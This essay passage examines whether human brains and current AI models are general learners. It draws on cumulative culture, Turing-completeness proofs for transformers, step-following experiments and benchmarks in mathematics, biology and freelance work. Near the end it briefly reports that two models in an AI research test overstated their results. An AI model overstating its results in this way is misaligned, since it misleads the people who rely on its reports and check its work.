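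### Inventing chess and the 747

Hassabis's two examples of human invention, chess and the 747, were each the work of many people. Chess developed from a game played in India about 1,400 years ago. It spread through Persia and the Arab world to Europe, where the queen gained its current powers only in the late 15th century. The 747 required about 75,000 engineering drawings, which would have taken one person 300 years at a rate of one per working day.

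In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits knowledge and adds to it. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but lacked the local knowledge. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently without the traditional preparation that makes it safe.

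A technology can improve without anyone understanding why. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. In chains of five, each person saw the last settings the previous person had tried. The wheels became faster along the chain, but people's understanding of the physics didn't improve. The 747's engineers certainly understood far more about what they were building than the participants did.

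Hassabis could reply that human brains must have some special ability, because no other animal has built anything like modern civilization. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box with three increasingly difficult stages to groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. At least two children solved the final stage in five of the eight children's groups. Only one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins solved it, though they had much more time. The children taught and copied one another, and the more they did so, the better they performed.

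Some animals learn from others what they couldn't work out alone. In 2024 researchers reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although bees without a teacher failed to solve it in up to 24 days. But no nonhuman species is known to have accumulated knowledge on anything like the human scale.

The human advantage may come more from being better at learning from others than from greater reasoning ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests about space, quantities and cause and effect, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right. In social tests, which included copying a solution, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees scored 36 per cent.

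A child can use this talent to learn a language, a board game or aerodynamics, so it isn't restricted to particular subjects. LeCun could still call it a specialization, since evolution seems to have favoured it in people. Until the 1930s, most people in the highlands of New Guinea had no contact with the industrial world, yet some of their children and grandchildren became doctors and pilots. Evolution could not have prepared them for either job in so short a time. Their success is good evidence that one human brain can learn a very wide range of things that other people already know, but weaker evidence of what it could discover alone.

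## How general today's AI models are

In his post, Hassabis described both foundation models and brains as approximate Turing machines that can learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to beat general ones. Researchers can test both ideas more directly than any claim about people, because they can prove theorems about a network's design, repeat a task thousands of times and compare a broad system with a narrow one.

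### In what sense transformers are Turing complete

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. It can use only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window) and stores numbers with a limited number of digits (its precision).

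A transformer does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems that a shallow logic circuit could solve. It can do far more if it first writes out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, because each new token can build on earlier ones. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

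Many proofs that transformers are Turing complete build on one that Jorge Pérez and colleagues published in 2019. In these proofs, the transformer writes a token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks back for the last symbol written there.

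To look back like this, the transformer needs access to everything it has written, so its context window must grow with every step. It also has to tell positions apart, and if it marks position i with 1/i, it needs 12 decimal places to distinguish position 1,000,000 from the next one. Pérez and colleagues assumed unlimited precision, while Merrill and Sabharwal needed precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces the required precision to the logarithm of a logarithm for the numbers that control attention. Going from a thousand steps to a million then adds about one bit, up to a constant factor.

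Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of parameters fixed. They store the Turing machine's tape in the context window, which they treat as a queue where the oldest token leaves as a new one arrives. The window then has to grow only with the memory a task needs, not with the number of steps. But the transformer may have to cycle through the whole queue to change one square. A million steps on a tape of a thousand squares could take around a billion tokens, or nearly four months at 100 tokens a second.

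Many earlier proofs also assumed that transformers attend only to the earlier tokens with the highest score. Real models use softmax, a formula that spreads some attention over all earlier tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax too, provided that the model encodes how far apart tokens are.

In *Position* (2026), Cui, Wei and He object that most of these proofs don't concern a single model. If the window or the precision has to grow, longer inputs require a different transformer, just as a logic circuit built for ten bits can't take eleven. The models people use have a fixed window, so their power depends on what happens when the text no longer fits.

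| When the text outgrows the window | Memory available | What the system still can't do for inputs of every length |
|---|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a short summary | A fixed amount | Check whether two strings are identical |
| The window moves along the text while new tokens join the end | In proportion to the input | Tasks that need much more memory than the input takes up |
| The model reads and writes an external memory | Unlimited | Only what no Turing machine can do |

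The limit in the top row is far off, because a window of a million tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens to choose from, can have 10^5,000,000 different contents. Such a model is a finite machine in the same way as a brain with no paper to write on.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. One reason is that rounding eventually makes different positions in a long text look alike. Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect, because the influence of any one token on the next prediction shrinks almost in proportion to the length of the text, while changing one digit in a long sum still changes the answer.

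The limit disappears if the model works as an agent, in a loop with memory outside the network. Qiao and colleagues tested this by having three open models evaluate expressions of up to 30 operations. The agent chose one operation at a time, computed it and put the result back into the expression. At 30 operations, it was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in a single reply. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

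These proofs show that suitable settings for a network exist, but not that training will find them. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested what training achieves in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, named after a ranking of tasks by the kind of memory they need. They trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of up to 500. Transformers failed even at some tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, such as determining whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s. Only networks with an added stack or tape did well on the harder tasks. The transformers were small and didn't write out their steps, so the results are weak evidence about today's models, but they show that training can fall far short of what a design allows.

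### How reliably models carry out long procedures

To count as an approximate Turing machine, a model should be able to follow a procedure for many steps before making an error. LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time can't do this. If the chance of an error is e at every step, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) finds grounds for optimism in the same formula, because a small gain in accuracy per step makes a model useful for much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693.

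Researchers tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model received a list assigning a number to every word, then had to keep a running total as it was given a series of words. When the models answered without reasoning first, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Their error rate also rose over time, partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in one turn, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate and no corrections, and neither assumption holds for these models.

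The most direct test of Hassabis's comparison is Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler's *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026). They generated 116 random Turing machines and had four language models carry out each machine's rules one step at a time, explaining their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy dropped below 25 per cent from 60 steps onward. A patient person with pencil and paper could probably do better, though all four models are older than the strongest current ones.

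*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in 15 models whose weights anyone can download. The models had to apply a list of basic arithmetic steps to two numbers. On average, they got 63 per cent of answers right with 5 steps and 20 per cent with 95. They also did worse when a step used results from several steps back. Size alone did not prevent the decline. Kimi-K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, was among the models whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points.

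One of the other models in that group, gpt-oss-120b, did much better on a longer procedure when it had suitable tools. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had it compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit code. The model had to call simple tools 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, it would finish correctly in only 14 per cent of runs. On one company's servers, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer and 21 of those answers were right, a success rate of 20 per cent across all runs.

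The model's success depended heavily on whether it could refer to its earlier reasoning. When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning from its context after each turn, it almost always failed. The weights were the same in both cases, so testing a model partly tests the software around it.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used such software to solve a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software gave each move to a separate call of the model and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and always the same wrong answer, its chance of solving the whole puzzle without voting is about 1 in 10^4,577. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in 970,000 and raises the chance of solving the puzzle to 34 per cent. A lead of four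 votes raises it to 99 per cent.

*LEAD* (2026) also found that models need to split long tasks into parts to stay reliable. People use similar methods, such as checking a sum twice or dividing work among clerks, so a model can need them and still be general. A model can also write a program to solve the puzzle and run it. But as Cui and colleagues note, a system that can run Python is Turing complete regardless of what the transformer contributes.

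None of these tests required a model to discover the procedure. They show that models can be unreliable at running programs but provide little evidence about whether models can discover them.

### Evidence that models predict like Solomonoff induction

A model that could learn anything computable could not favour any narrow class of patterns. The ideal case is Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss preliminary evidence that modern networks roughly approximate it.

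They attribute the success of neural networks to which functions a network tends to learn when many would fit the data. They reject the common explanation that a large enough network can represent almost any function, because a histogram with enough bars can do that too, and no one would expect it to be able to write an essay.

Some of Ebtekar and colleagues' evidence concerns networks before training. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a large network with randomly chosen settings is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much smaller network could compute. Random settings that happen to fit the data therefore tend to give a fairly simple rule, which is more likely to work on new cases. But a small network isn't quite the same as a short program, and engineers train networks by gradual adjustment, not random search. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends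 to all short programs.

Other evidence is that trained language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. Several researchers have argued that this resembles Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind tried to produce the resemblance deliberately by training networks to predict the output of random programs run for a limited time. To predict well, a network must infer from the first part of a sequence what kind of program is producing it.

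Such training can't be the whole explanation, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that the network's design must already favour some continuations of a new sequence over others. Ebtekar and colleagues want researchers to measure that preference in untrained networks. The evidence so far supports a weaker version of Hassabis's claim, that these networks have a broad bias towards simple patterns. No network can have the full ability, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable learner.

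### Generalists against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that generalists tend to perform worse than specialists. A species that can live in many places is seldom the best adapted to any of them. Similarly, training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They accept that training on several related tasks can help, so their argument depends on how much the tasks have in common.

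In mathematics, language models have scored higher than earlier systems built for the subject. In 2024, DeepMind entered two purpose-built systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four of the six problems, reaching silver-medal standard. However, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, reaching gold-medal standard.

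Aristotle, Harmonic's purpose-built system for writing proofs a computer can check, also solved five Olympiad problems in 2025. Google's language model was partly a specialist, because Google had given it extra training in mathematics and some general advice on Olympiad problems. But a general model can evidently become extremely good at mathematics. By September 2026, OpenAI's general-use model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

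Protein folding fits the prediction much better. AlphaFold's designers built the network around protein structure and trained it on data that a language model would learn little from reading. Yet within biology, a broader system later overtook narrower ones. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins more accurately than standard programs built only for that task. These tasks involve the same physics and chemistry, so learning one helps with another.

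LeCun often uses robots to show how far AI is from animal intelligence, and none of the robots in the 2023 Open X-Embodiment project came close to a cat's agility. In that project, a large group of laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot to test whether robots benefit from general training. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than the laboratory's own method. Where a laboratory had plenty, the same model did no better than a specialist model, but a much larger model trained on the pool did better. Negative transfer may therefore be partly due to small networks.

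LeCun's other favourite example is driving, which he points out a teenager can learn in about 20 hours, or around 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their software has covered tens of billions of miles in simulation. Waymo's example supports the prediction that companies will build specialists for valuable tasks. It doesn't support the idea that specialists learn quickly, and learning speed is how Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure intelligence. The teenager learns faster largely because she already knows, from experience outside driving, how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

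The prediction is also hard to refute, because Goldfeder and colleagues can count a generalist's success as support for specialization. They allow that a generalist might match a protein-folding specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", as in models that send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks. The same reasoning applies to a brain with separate areas for sight and movement, but Hassabis calls a whole system general because of what it can learn, regardless of how its parts divide the work.

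### New tasks and familiar ones

Success in mathematics, biology and driving doesn't show how much one system can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

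GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve, but fails at almost four in five ordinary freelance jobs. If generality means succeeding at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose, its mathematics score greatly overstates its generality. The index of freelance jobs mainly measures performance on familiar kinds of work, since most of them are described in the models' training data. Scores on the index also rose sharply within about a year because companies trained new models. The rise doesn't show that any one model improved by doing the jobs, which would be closer to the continual learning that Hassabis says is missing.

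Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from only a few examples. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, leading models solved less than 5 per cent of the puzzles, although every puzzle had been solved by at least two people. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved more than half. Models can evidently learn unfamiliar rules from a few examples. But developers can train them on thousands of similar puzzles, so a high score may partly reflect practice with the format.

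A model can sometimes learn from examples when it can't follow instructions. In Gangloff and Hůla's experiments, a small network couldn't use unfamiliar Sudoku-like rules in symbolic form, but seeing two solved puzzles helped. The researchers found that the main obstacle was that the network had seen too few combinations of rules in training, rather than its size. If large models are similar, their range depends heavily on the variety of their training data, which is much wider than any one person's experience.

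Epoch AI, a research group, set a more demanding test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

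This is one problem from one field, and most people would achieve nothing on it. It resembles Hassabis's Einstein test on a small scale and shares the difficulty of keeping the answer out of the training data. Two strong models of 2026, with a generous but finite budget, fell well short of what a few human researchers had done. Their failure doesn't show that their architecture could never learn to make such discoveries, because Hassabis allows unlimited time and data.
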